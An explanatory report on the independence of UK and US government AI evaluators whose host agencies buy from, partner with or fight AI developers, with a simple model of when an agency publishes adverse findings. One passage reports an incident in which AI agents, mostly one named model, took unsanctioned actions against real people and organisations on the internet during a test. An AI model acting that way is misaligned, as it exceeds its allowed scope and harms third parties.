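# Independence of government AI evaluators whose agencies depend on developers

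## What does it mean for a government AI evaluator to be independent?

A government AI evaluator is a public office that tests advanced AI models and reports the results. Several governments have set one up since 2023, usually as a small unit inside a larger ministry or agency (the host agency). The tests look for abilities and behaviour that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator is independent to the extent that it would choose the same tests, reach the same conclusions and write the same reports whichever company had developed the model. The host agency can make this difficult because it may need the developer for other purposes.

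Britain ran into this problem in 2026. In January Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had selected it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant would first help people look for work. In the same announcement Anthropic mentioned that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British evaluator, which was then part of DSIT, tests its models. That spring AISI tested Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had itself judged too dangerous to release. Within a week, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, AISI warned publicly that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. DSIT was preparing to offer job seekers an assistant built with Anthropic while its own institute was telling the public that Anthropic's newest model was dangerous.

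AISI did publish its warning, but Anthropic had already declared Mythos dangerous, so it probably did the company little harm. The episode is weak evidence of what AISI would have done if its results had contradicted Anthropic, or if it had found a fault in the model behind the GOV.UK assistant.

### The main evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI has no statutory basis. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, and it cannot impose decisions on them.

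On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government. The Government Digital Service, whose staff were to work with Anthropic's engineers on the GOV.UK assistant, went to the department for culture and media, so AISI and that project are no longer in the same department. However, responsibility for getting the civil service to adopt AI moved to the Cabinet Office along with AISI.

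The American evaluator, which is much smaller, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that it was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's allocation, and had no permanent leader. The executive branch sets its remit. When CAISI announced agreements in 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

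The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so its authority comes from legislation. AISI and CAISI rely instead on ministers' instructions and developers' consent.

### What they test for, and what counts as bad news

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its developer releases it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) before it was renamed from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, describes how the office runs one. Staff design the tests and outline the report before the model arrives, because they have little time between getting access and the release. They begin with automated tests that take a few days. These include banks of questions and exercises in which the model works alone through many steps to find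 a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. If the results show a worrying jump over earlier models, specialists spend a week or two attacking the model by hand. In the most serious cases, the work can take several weeks and include studies of whether people do a task better with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. AISI then reports back to the developer, ideally before release.

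An adverse finding is a test result or judgement that could harm a developer's sales, reputation or freedom to release a model. The Mythos warning concerned a dangerous capability. Other findings concern failed safeguards, which are the filters and training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. CEPA reported that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025.

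A model can also misbehave under test. In the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* on a cyber exercise of July 2026, AISI listed 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents had aimed at real people and organisations on the open internet, and attributed 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5. (AISI shared the blame, since it had left internet access on and had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran.)

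Finally, an evaluator may find that a developer's public claim about a model is false, for example that an advertised safeguard does not work. This is arguably the most awkward kind of finding to publish. Customers can also learn from a warning about capability that the product is powerful, whereas a false claim reflects on the company's honesty and can embarrass an agency that bought the product because of it.

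### Why governments test models themselves

Developers test their own models, and they have an obvious interest in the result. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this conflict of interest among the main problems in deciding who should write the tests. The paper compares government-led work with three alternatives: contractors working with government, outside organisations with grants, and the developers themselves. Private testing firms have a similar problem because, as the Associated Press pointed out, the large developers can limit the firms' access and stop using their services.

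The AI Security Institute (AISI) based its case for independent evaluation on the same conflict. It argued that outside evaluators can check companies' claims about capabilities and safety, and that their legitimacy comes from their independence and "absence of conflicts of interest", including in the choice of which risks to examine. A state body can also use national security information in its tests and give ministers early knowledge of what is coming. But AISI thought the science was too young for an evaluator to certify a model as safe.

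AISI's list of benefits also includes acting as a "constructive partner" to developers, giving them feedback so that they can repair their safeguards. Being both evaluator and partner works well enough while the developer wants to hear about the flaw and has time to fix it. The roles conflict when the developer disputes the result or wants to release anyway, because an office that has presented itself as a partner then risks losing that relationship. AISI also doesn't discuss its host department. It assumes that a government evaluator has no conflicts of interest, but a department that buys from a developer introduces one of its own.

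### Four steps at which independence can fail

For an adverse finding to have an effect, someone must choose what to test, the testers must find a problem, they must report it, and someone must act on it. An office can be free at one step and blocked at the next.

**Choosing what to test.** In 2023 Rishi Sunak, as Prime Minister, promised that the British institute would examine all the risks of AI, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. In February 2025 DSIT renamed it and stated that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as McKeon (2025) reported in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. The minister, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work would not change. He announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. In DSIT's press release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to Claude's use in public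 services and to further testing by AISI. Neither account links the narrower remit to the partnership, but together they show that the department that sought a partnership with the developer also set the limits of the testing.

The American task list has a slant too. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists assessing the capabilities of both American and adversary systems among the office's tasks, but the task of looking for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour mentions only adversaries' systems. A test for national security risks might still find the same defect in an American model, but CAISSI has not been specifically tasked with looking for it there.

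An evaluator also needs access to a model before it can make choices about testing it, and AISI's freedom to publish doesn't help if it never receives the model. Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* that AISI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month.

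A developer can hand over a model and still keep an evaluator from learning much about it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for a version of each model without its trained refusals, the ability to turn off safeguards and train the model further, and regular technical talks with the developer's staff. It also wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests. Without such access, testers may see a model refuse a request and never learn whether it could have carried the request out. Too little time can also limit what they learn. AISI warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, but testers may have time only for those before a tight release date. These limits are hard for outsiders to detect, because a clean report can result from either a shallow test or a harmless model.

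An evaluator can report its findings to at least three audiences: the developer, ministers and the public. AISI told the developer of GPT-5 about weaknesses in the model, and a report like that may make the public safer even if nobody else hears about it. AISI has also briefed the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks in a letter that he asked it to publish on 30 November 2026, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The public was able to read the letter because he wanted it published.

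An evaluator can also tell the public directly, but it may not be able to speak freely. AISI published an account of the July incident that named the developers, along with a technical report, but it declined interviews with Scientific American, and the government did not make its staff available. CAISSI is in a worse position because it had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. An office that doesn't publish could still find problems and report them to officials without any customer or legislator learning of them.

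Neither AISI nor CAISI decides whether a model goes on sale. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged companies that could not control a model's risks not to release it. IT Pro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, on the plans he announced: "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A developer can therefore release a model unchanged even if the evaluator has chosen freely what to test, tested it thoroughly and published its findings in full. That would be a lack of power more than a lack of independence, but the two are connected, because an evaluator that can only persuade a developer has to stay on good terms with it.

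### Dependence on developers and control by governments

Two kinds of dependence can produce a failure at any of these steps. The evaluator depends on the developer for access to the model, the settings and technical help, all of which the developer can withdraw under a voluntary agreement. The host agency depends on the developer for other things, which may be a product, investment or goodwill. DSIT's own goals depended heavily on the industry while it housed AISI. In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT listed among its achievements the first AI Growth Zones and a Sovereign AI Unit backed by up to £500 million.

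An evaluator's dependence on developers for access to models and its host agency's dependence on their products need different remedies. A law that compelled developers to hand over their models would end the evaluator's fear of losing access, but the host agency would need the products as much as before. Moving the evaluator to an agency that buys nothing from developers would solve that second problem, but the evaluator would still fear losing access. AISI's transfer in July 2026 separated it from the GOV.UK project but left access to models as voluntary as before.

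Political control is different from dependence on developers. A government may want silence, or want to be told first, for reasons unrelated to needing a company. Britain's access to new models depended on a foreign government as well as on the companies, so AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 may not have been a case of a developer punishing or avoiding its tester. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Mint. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic's stated reason was that only a set of American organisations had the model. AISI had meanwhile tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and by October it was testing the latest generation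 again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan still conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" could not count on any arrangement being permanent, as quoted in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

In practice, the causes of dependence can overlap. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the center's findings could now be softened to suit the technology industry, which would make the center dependent on industry through political control. Others expect the closer tie to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The reporting arrangement alone is not enough to tell which view is right.

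A protected partner is a company, person or state that an agency cannot easily replace and therefore has reason to shield from scrutiny. A department that could switch to another supplier next month has much less to fear from a bad test result than one that has built a public service around a single company's model. Regulatory capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. The term fits evaluators only loosely, since most of them regulate nothing, and a protected partner can escape scrutiny without the evaluator being captured. Even if the testers are rigorous and unsympathetic to the developer, an official in the host agency who has a service to launch may hold back their report.

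## In what ways do these agencies depend on developers?

American and British agencies depend on AI developers for unreleased models to test, finished models to use, technical expertise and investment. The evaluators mainly need the unreleased models. The rest matters more to their host agencies and to other parts of government that neither house nor direct an evaluator, such as the Pentagon. A company can be a protected partner of one agency and matter little to another, so it helps to ask which agencies would suffer if the company stopped cooperating.

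### Access to unreleased models

An evaluator can test a model that is already on sale as any customer could, but it needs the developer's consent to test one before release. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024, SC Media reported, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

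In August 2024 the American institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, do joint research with the companies on how to test them, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the British institute. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company could have broken its commitments without breaking the law.

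CAISI renegotiated its agreements with these two companies and, in May 2026, reached new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts.

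CAISI also announced that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes leave the safeguards on. The announcement mentions no duty to supply a particular model by a particular date, and it also describes the product improvements that follow from testing as voluntary. A developer can apparently stay within its agreement while withholding the version of a model that testers would most like to see.

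A second American channel opened in the summer of 2026 under a June executive order, which lets developers give the federal government a qualifying model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is also voluntary, and the White House has excluded open-weight models, whose inner settings anyone can download and change. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the framework for these tests. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a participating developer has agreed to provide, or notice if it provides less.

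Britain's AISI did not receive Anthropic's newest model in September 2026, but was testing the latest generation again in October. Its legal position had not changed. The companies and the White House decided which models it received.

Only a developer can give an evaluator access to its unreleased models. CAISI has agreements with five companies and could keep operating if one withdrew, but it would then know much less about that company's next model, which might be the one that most needed testing. Each developer therefore has some leverage over the evaluator, however many others cooperate.

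### Office software

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the US government. In August 2025 it signed agreements covering OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), reports that some departments have since given such models to all their staff. The White House budget office has told agencies to adopt AI faster and to simplify how they buy it.

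In March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum with GSA to support USAi, a platform on which agencies can try out and compare AI models. According to Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, CAISI would contribute ways to measure how AI systems perform in agencies' daily work, guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it, and tools for monitoring it afterwards. The two offices also agreed to develop other resources to help agencies buy and adopt AI.

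The partnership's stated aims are to speed up adoption and improve security, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. These aims can conflict. If CAISI found that a popular model leaked confidential data, the finding would improve security but slow adoption. CAISI's partner, GSA, has a programme to deliver and would have to explain the delay.

Still, a sensible buyer wants to find faults before it deploys a product, and GSA has at least three suppliers. It could drop one much more easily than CAISI could replace access to that company's unreleased models. A bad result about Gemini alone might therefore not bother GSA much. A result that applied to every supplier's model would be harder to accept, because it would call the adoption programme into question.

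Buying models can also give the government a right to test them. GSA has drafted a contract clause that would let it evaluate the AI systems it buys for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". If GSA adopted the clause, suppliers would be contractually required to give the government some access. The clause probably wouldn't cover models that a company had not yet offered for sale, and it wouldn't guarantee that anyone outside government saw the results. GSA did not respond when FedScoop asked how it evaluates models and whether it plans to publish the assessments.

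Replacing Anthropic on the GOV.UK assistant would be harder for the British government than dropping one finished product would be for GSA. The government might have to redesign the service, and the cost of switching will probably grow as more people use the assistant.

### The National Security Agency's two roles

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, now also tests AI models. Its director decides, in consultation with other offices, which models are good enough at hacking to warrant extra scrutiny under the June order. The NSA must maintain a classified benchmark to support those decisions. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of that assessment, although they can refuse to hand over a model before release.

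The NSA also wants the models for its own work. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland in August 2026 (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency was talking to developers both to evaluate their models and to acquire the best ones sooner (Bennet, 2026, *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access*).

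Kosiba did not name the models the NSA was using. But Defense One cited a New York Times report in which current and former officials said the agency was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally. They said the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and was assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

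As a tester, the NSA has a reason to restrict a model that is very good at breaking into networks, but as a user it has a reason to want that model. It therefore has little reason to play down a model's hacking ability when it briefs the rest of government. It has more reason to hesitate over a result that might lead the developer to withdraw the model or weaken abilities the agency finds useful. The public would have trouble detecting such hesitation because the benchmark is secret, and even the developer may not learn how its model scored.

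Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. A national security directive issued in June told intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. It also encouraged the government to use a diverse group of suppliers to avoid depending on one company. An agency can do both only while several companies have comparable models. Defense One noted that OpenAI and others had introduced models with similar abilities to Mythos, which should make Anthropic easier to replace than when it unveiled the model.

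### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If agencies always shielded the suppliers they used, the Pentagon would have shielded Anthropic. In 2026 it blacklisted the company instead.

The Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies in 2025. Each allowed it to spend up to $200 million, though it may have spent far less. Anthropic signed its agreement in July. The military later used Claude in classified systems, reportedly including in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera.

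The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February Anthropic rejected a demand from the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop these limits. On 3 March Hegseth decided to bar the company's products from the Pentagon's supply chain. He relied on two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense). The government normally reserves the "supply chain risk" label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic lost its military contracts, and the Pentagon could stop its other contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

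Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and won the first case. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under the narrower law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Her permanent injunction still blocks that designation.

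In the second case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the courts could disagree on the same facts. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI safety.

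The majority relied on Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this concern reasonable. The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the majority thought it was enough that the company had trained Claude and could in theory send updates. The majority also counted the refusals against Anthropic, even though the company had later resolved them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the Act as requiring malicious intent, as the narrower law does.

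The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expected the full court to agree to it because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

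On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These restrictions are broader than the two limits Anthropic had insisted on in the negotiations.

The Pentagon nevertheless found it hard to stop using Claude. CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, obtained exceptions that let it use Mythos. Michael himself had described Mythos in May as "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair weaknesses in software. The Pentagon had agreements with three other developers, but replacing Anthropic took months and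 at least one agency was reluctant to try.

A government's need for a supplier thus doesn't guarantee the supplier protection. The Pentagon could tolerate a risky product more easily than a supplier that claimed a say in how the military used it. An evaluator could therefore come under pressure in either direction. Officials who need a company may want a mild report about its model, and officials fighting a company in court may want a harsh one. They could apply this pressure without ordering anyone to change a result, for example by asking for more tests of one company's models and fewer of another's.

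The dispute is only indirect evidence about evaluators, because it concerned terms of use, and the lawyers' summaries of the rulings don't mention any CAISI test. CAISI is also in the Commerce Department, which is not responsible for the Pentagon's contracts. Even so, a developer that saw the government blacklist a competitor for saying no may feel less free to decline CAISI's voluntary agreements.

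### Money, expertise and industrial policy

CAISI, as the American center is now called, is small enough to need outside help. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). OpenAI was not offering its own money. It may have wanted a more competent tester, or a single federal office to deal with, and CAISI was already the industry's main point of contact in the government for AI testing. But if Congress raised the budget, the center would owe part of its growth to lobbying by a company whose models it tests.

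A small office also has to get expertise from outside. In October 2026 Scale AI, a San Francisco company, published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as a way for agencies to judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The center could find another partner to write such a test, since universities and other testing firms do similar work. It would have more difficulty judging the quality of a partner's test without its own specialists.

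Developers also want to hire those specialists. A tester who might apply for a job at OpenAI next year has a personal reason not to embarrass the company, and one who used to work there may find old colleagues' explanations easier to believe. But a tester who has worked at a developer also knows where to look for problems. CAISI has had trouble keeping even its leaders. The Commerce Department hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. AISI is larger and can do more of its own work.

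The host agencies depend on developers in a broader sense, because their job includes helping the national AI industry succeed. CAISI's agreements are partly meant to inform the government about international competition in AI. A report that an American model was dangerous or worse than advertised could help the Commerce Department protect the public, but it could also help a foreign rival win customers. DSIT had a similar conflict between its aims while it housed AISI.

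It is becoming harder to say which agency directs the American evaluator, CAISI. In October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center six months earlier. The move would take the testers further from the Commerce Department's dealings with industry and bring them closer to the people who set AI policy for the whole government, including for the agencies that buy the models.

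### What developers need from the state

Developers also depend on the government. FAI lists several things that the executive branch can grant or withhold. The Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips that AI companies rely on, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce competition law, and a product needs security approval before agencies may buy it. The government can also end contracts. In another version of the essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that this lets officials impose conditions, and that a company may change its models without being asked if it thinks that pleasing the administration will speed up an approval or help it win a contract.

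Their main worry is that a president or senior official could obtain a model with a hidden loyalty to himself. They think the executive branch has "every incentive" to catch a model that secretly favours its developer. This is plausible for finding the flaw, but an agency could still have reasons to keep quiet about it. A department that had given the model to all its staff might well prefer to have it repaired privately than to report the flaw publicly.

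Anthropic's experience shows that the government has real but limited leverage over developers. The company estimates that its exclusion from military work cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul, so investors evidently thought it could prosper without the Pentagon. The government also harmed itself when it used its power, because the export dispute interrupted the NSA's access to Mythos 5.

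In principle this leverage could make evaluators more independent, because a developer that needs an export licence from the Commerce Department has a reason to stay on good terms with Commerce's testers, even after a bad report. But the testers can't grant or refuse the licence. Their superiors decide how to use the government's power, and in 2026 the administration used it to seek better contract terms and to keep new models from AISI. Britain has less leverage, since the leading developers are American companies that depend far more on decisions in Washington.

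The dependences differ in who holds them and in how easily the agency could turn to someone else:

| What the agency needs | Who needs it | How easily could it replace the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models, often with safeguards removed | The evaluators: CAISSI and AISI | It could not. Only the developer can supply its own unreleased model. |
| Office AI tools | GSA and the agencies it buys for; CAISSI helps with testing | Fairly easily. GSA has agreements covering three companies' products. |
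| An AI assistant for GOV.UK | DSIT until July 2026, then the department for culture and media | With growing difficulty as the service comes to rely on Anthropic's work. |
| Models for military operations | The Pentagon, which does not house CAISSI | Easily on paper, with four suppliers. In practice the military was still using Claude after talks with Anthropic collapsed. |
| Models that can find weaknesses in networks | The NSA, which also tests models | With difficulty at first, more easily as rivals catch up with Mythos. |
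| Help with writing tests | CAISSI | Fairly easily, if it has the money and enough specialists to judge the work. |
| Investment and a successful AI industry | The Commerce Department; DSIT while it housed AISI | With difficulty. Few companies build frontier models, and Britain relies mainly on American ones. |

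## How does dependence change what an overseer reports, and by how much?

An agency that publishes a bad result about a developer risks losing whatever it needs from that developer. It may publish anyway if the risk is small or the finding is important enough. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, and some have measured how much it changes what overseers report about factories and banks. AI evaluators are too new, and have published too little, for a similar study.

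### The theory of capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries often capture their regulators and end up with rules that benefit themselves. His argument challenged the public-interest view, which holds that governments oversee industries to protect everyone else. The usual explanation for capture is that a company with a fortune at stake will work hard to influence a rule, while millions of customers with a few dollars each at stake will not.

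*Banking Regulation, Regulatory Capture and Inequality*, published in the economics journal *Public Choice*, is one attempt to test the two views against each other. If regulators served the public, bank regulation might make incomes more equal, whereas captured regulators would favour the banks. The study found that more banking supervision went with greater inequality, which fits capture. But the test is loose, because many other things affect inequality.

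Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole made the theory more exact in 1991. In their model, a regulator learns things about a company that the legislature above it can't observe. The regulator can hide this evidence but can't fabricate it. A company that wants to influence the regulator therefore rewards it for keeping quiet, perhaps with the prospect of a job or an easy working relationship. This version fits AI evaluators better, because they usually have no rules to bend in a company's favour but do know things about unreleased models that legislators and customers don't.

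An AI evaluator and its host agency may keep quiet for fear of losing something they already have from the developer, such as early access or a working product. This can happen even if the developer offers and threatens nothing, whereas capture theory mostly concerns what an industry offers its overseer.

### When is it worth publishing?

Suppose an agency has an adverse finding and must decide whether to publish it. A simple rule for this choice is that it publishes if

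b > pA + qC

Here b is how much the agency values publishing. A is the value of future access to the developer's models, and p is the chance that publishing will end that access. C is the value of the host agency's other stakes in the company, such as a public service built on its model, and q is the chance that publishing will damage them. The right-hand side is the expected loss from publishing.

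In an invented example, b is 10, A is 40 and p is 0.2, so the expected loss of access is 8. C is 60 and q is 0.1, which adds an expected loss of 6. The total expected loss from publishing is 14, more than the benefit of 10, so the agency stays silent.

Now suppose a law obliges developers to hand over their models (compelled access). The developer can no longer retaliate by withholding them, so p falls to 0. The cost of publishing falls to 6 and the agency publishes. But if the host agency's other stakes are twice as large, at 120, the cost is 12 even under compelled access, and the agency stays silent. Only separating the evaluator from its host agency will then help:

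| Arrangement | Expected loss of access | Expected loss to host agency | Total cost | Does it publish, if b = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access, host's stakes 60 | 8 | 6 | 14 | No |
| Compelled access, host's stakes 60 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Compelled access, host's stakes 120 | 0 | 12 | 12 | No |
| Voluntary access, evaluator separate from host | 8 | 0 | 8 | Yes |

In this example, separation works even while access stays voluntary, but it would fail if the evaluator valued future access enough. If that access were worth 60 to the evaluator, the expected loss of access would be 12, and even a fully separate evaluator would keep quiet. Someone proposing a reform therefore has to know which of the two losses is larger in the agency concerned.

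The chance of retaliation, p, also matters more than whether a statute exists. With the host's stakes at 60, the agency will publish if p is below 0.1. A developer with a record of tolerating bad reports could bring p that low without any law. But a compelled-access law would leave p above zero if developers could evade it by delaying or by sending a weaker version of the model.

Graver findings are more valuable to publish, but they also do the developer more harm and give it more reason to retaliate, so an agency may withhold even these. If a finding is four times as valuable to publish but also makes both losses four times as likely, the agency compares a value of 40 with an expected loss of 56 and still stays silent. Publication is easiest when the finding matters a great deal and the developer has little reason to object, as was probably the case with AISI's warning about Claude Mythos.

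The host agency's stake can also be negative if it is in a dispute with the company, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic. If C is minus 60, the penalty for publishing is only 2, and the agency would publish a finding that it would consider too weak to publish about any other company. Readers should then be more sceptical of a harsh report than of a mild one.

The rule treats the evaluator and its host agency as a single decision-maker, which they usually aren't. An evaluator that could publish without anyone's approval could ignore C, unless its host agency could punish it afterwards through its budget or appointments.

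The same calculation can influence what staff test. If they expect that their superiors won't publish a certain kind of finding, they have less reason to spend scarce weeks looking for it, and it may go unreported without anyone suppressing it.

### What silence tells an outsider

An outsider can't see any of these quantities and often knows only that no report has appeared. The lack of a report is still evidence of bad results if the agency is more willing to publish good results than bad ones.

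Suppose 30% of tests produce an adverse finding, and the agency publishes 60% of its benign results but only 20% of its adverse ones. Out of 100 tests, 30 have adverse results, and the agency publishes 6 and withholds 24. The other 70 are benign, and it publishes 42 and withholds 28. If an outsider knows that a test took place but sees no report, the probability that the result was adverse is 24 out of 52, or about 46%, compared with 30% for all tests.

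The published reports, by contrast, understate how often tests found a serious problem. Only 6 of the 48 reports are adverse, or one in eight, but three in ten tests found a serious problem.

How much a reader can infer from silence depends on how reliably the agency publishes benign results. If it published 95% of them, and still only 20% of the adverse ones, silence would raise the probability of an adverse finding to 87%. An agency that wants to hide adverse results therefore has to withhold many benign ones as well. That may be hard to sustain, since a developer whose model did well has good reason to ask for the report to be published.

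Under a blanket ban on publishing, the agency withholds all 100 results and the probability stays at 30%. A ban hides problems better than selective publication does, because outsiders can no longer treat a missing report as a sign of a problem. CAISSI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, so its silence about a particular model after that is no sign that it found anything wrong.

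This inference only works if outsiders know that a test took place. When an agency doesn't announce its tests, a missing report could just mean that nobody examined the model. The inference also doesn't reveal why an agency stayed silent. An evaluator might hold back a finding about biological weapons because the details would help an attacker, or because the developer needs time to fix the problem. Silence is still evidence of an adverse finding in these cases, even though the agency has done nothing wrong.

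### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how dependence affects reporting comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, from an auditor they choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test what would happen if plants did not choose or pay their auditors, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

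The existing system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

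The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lot and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

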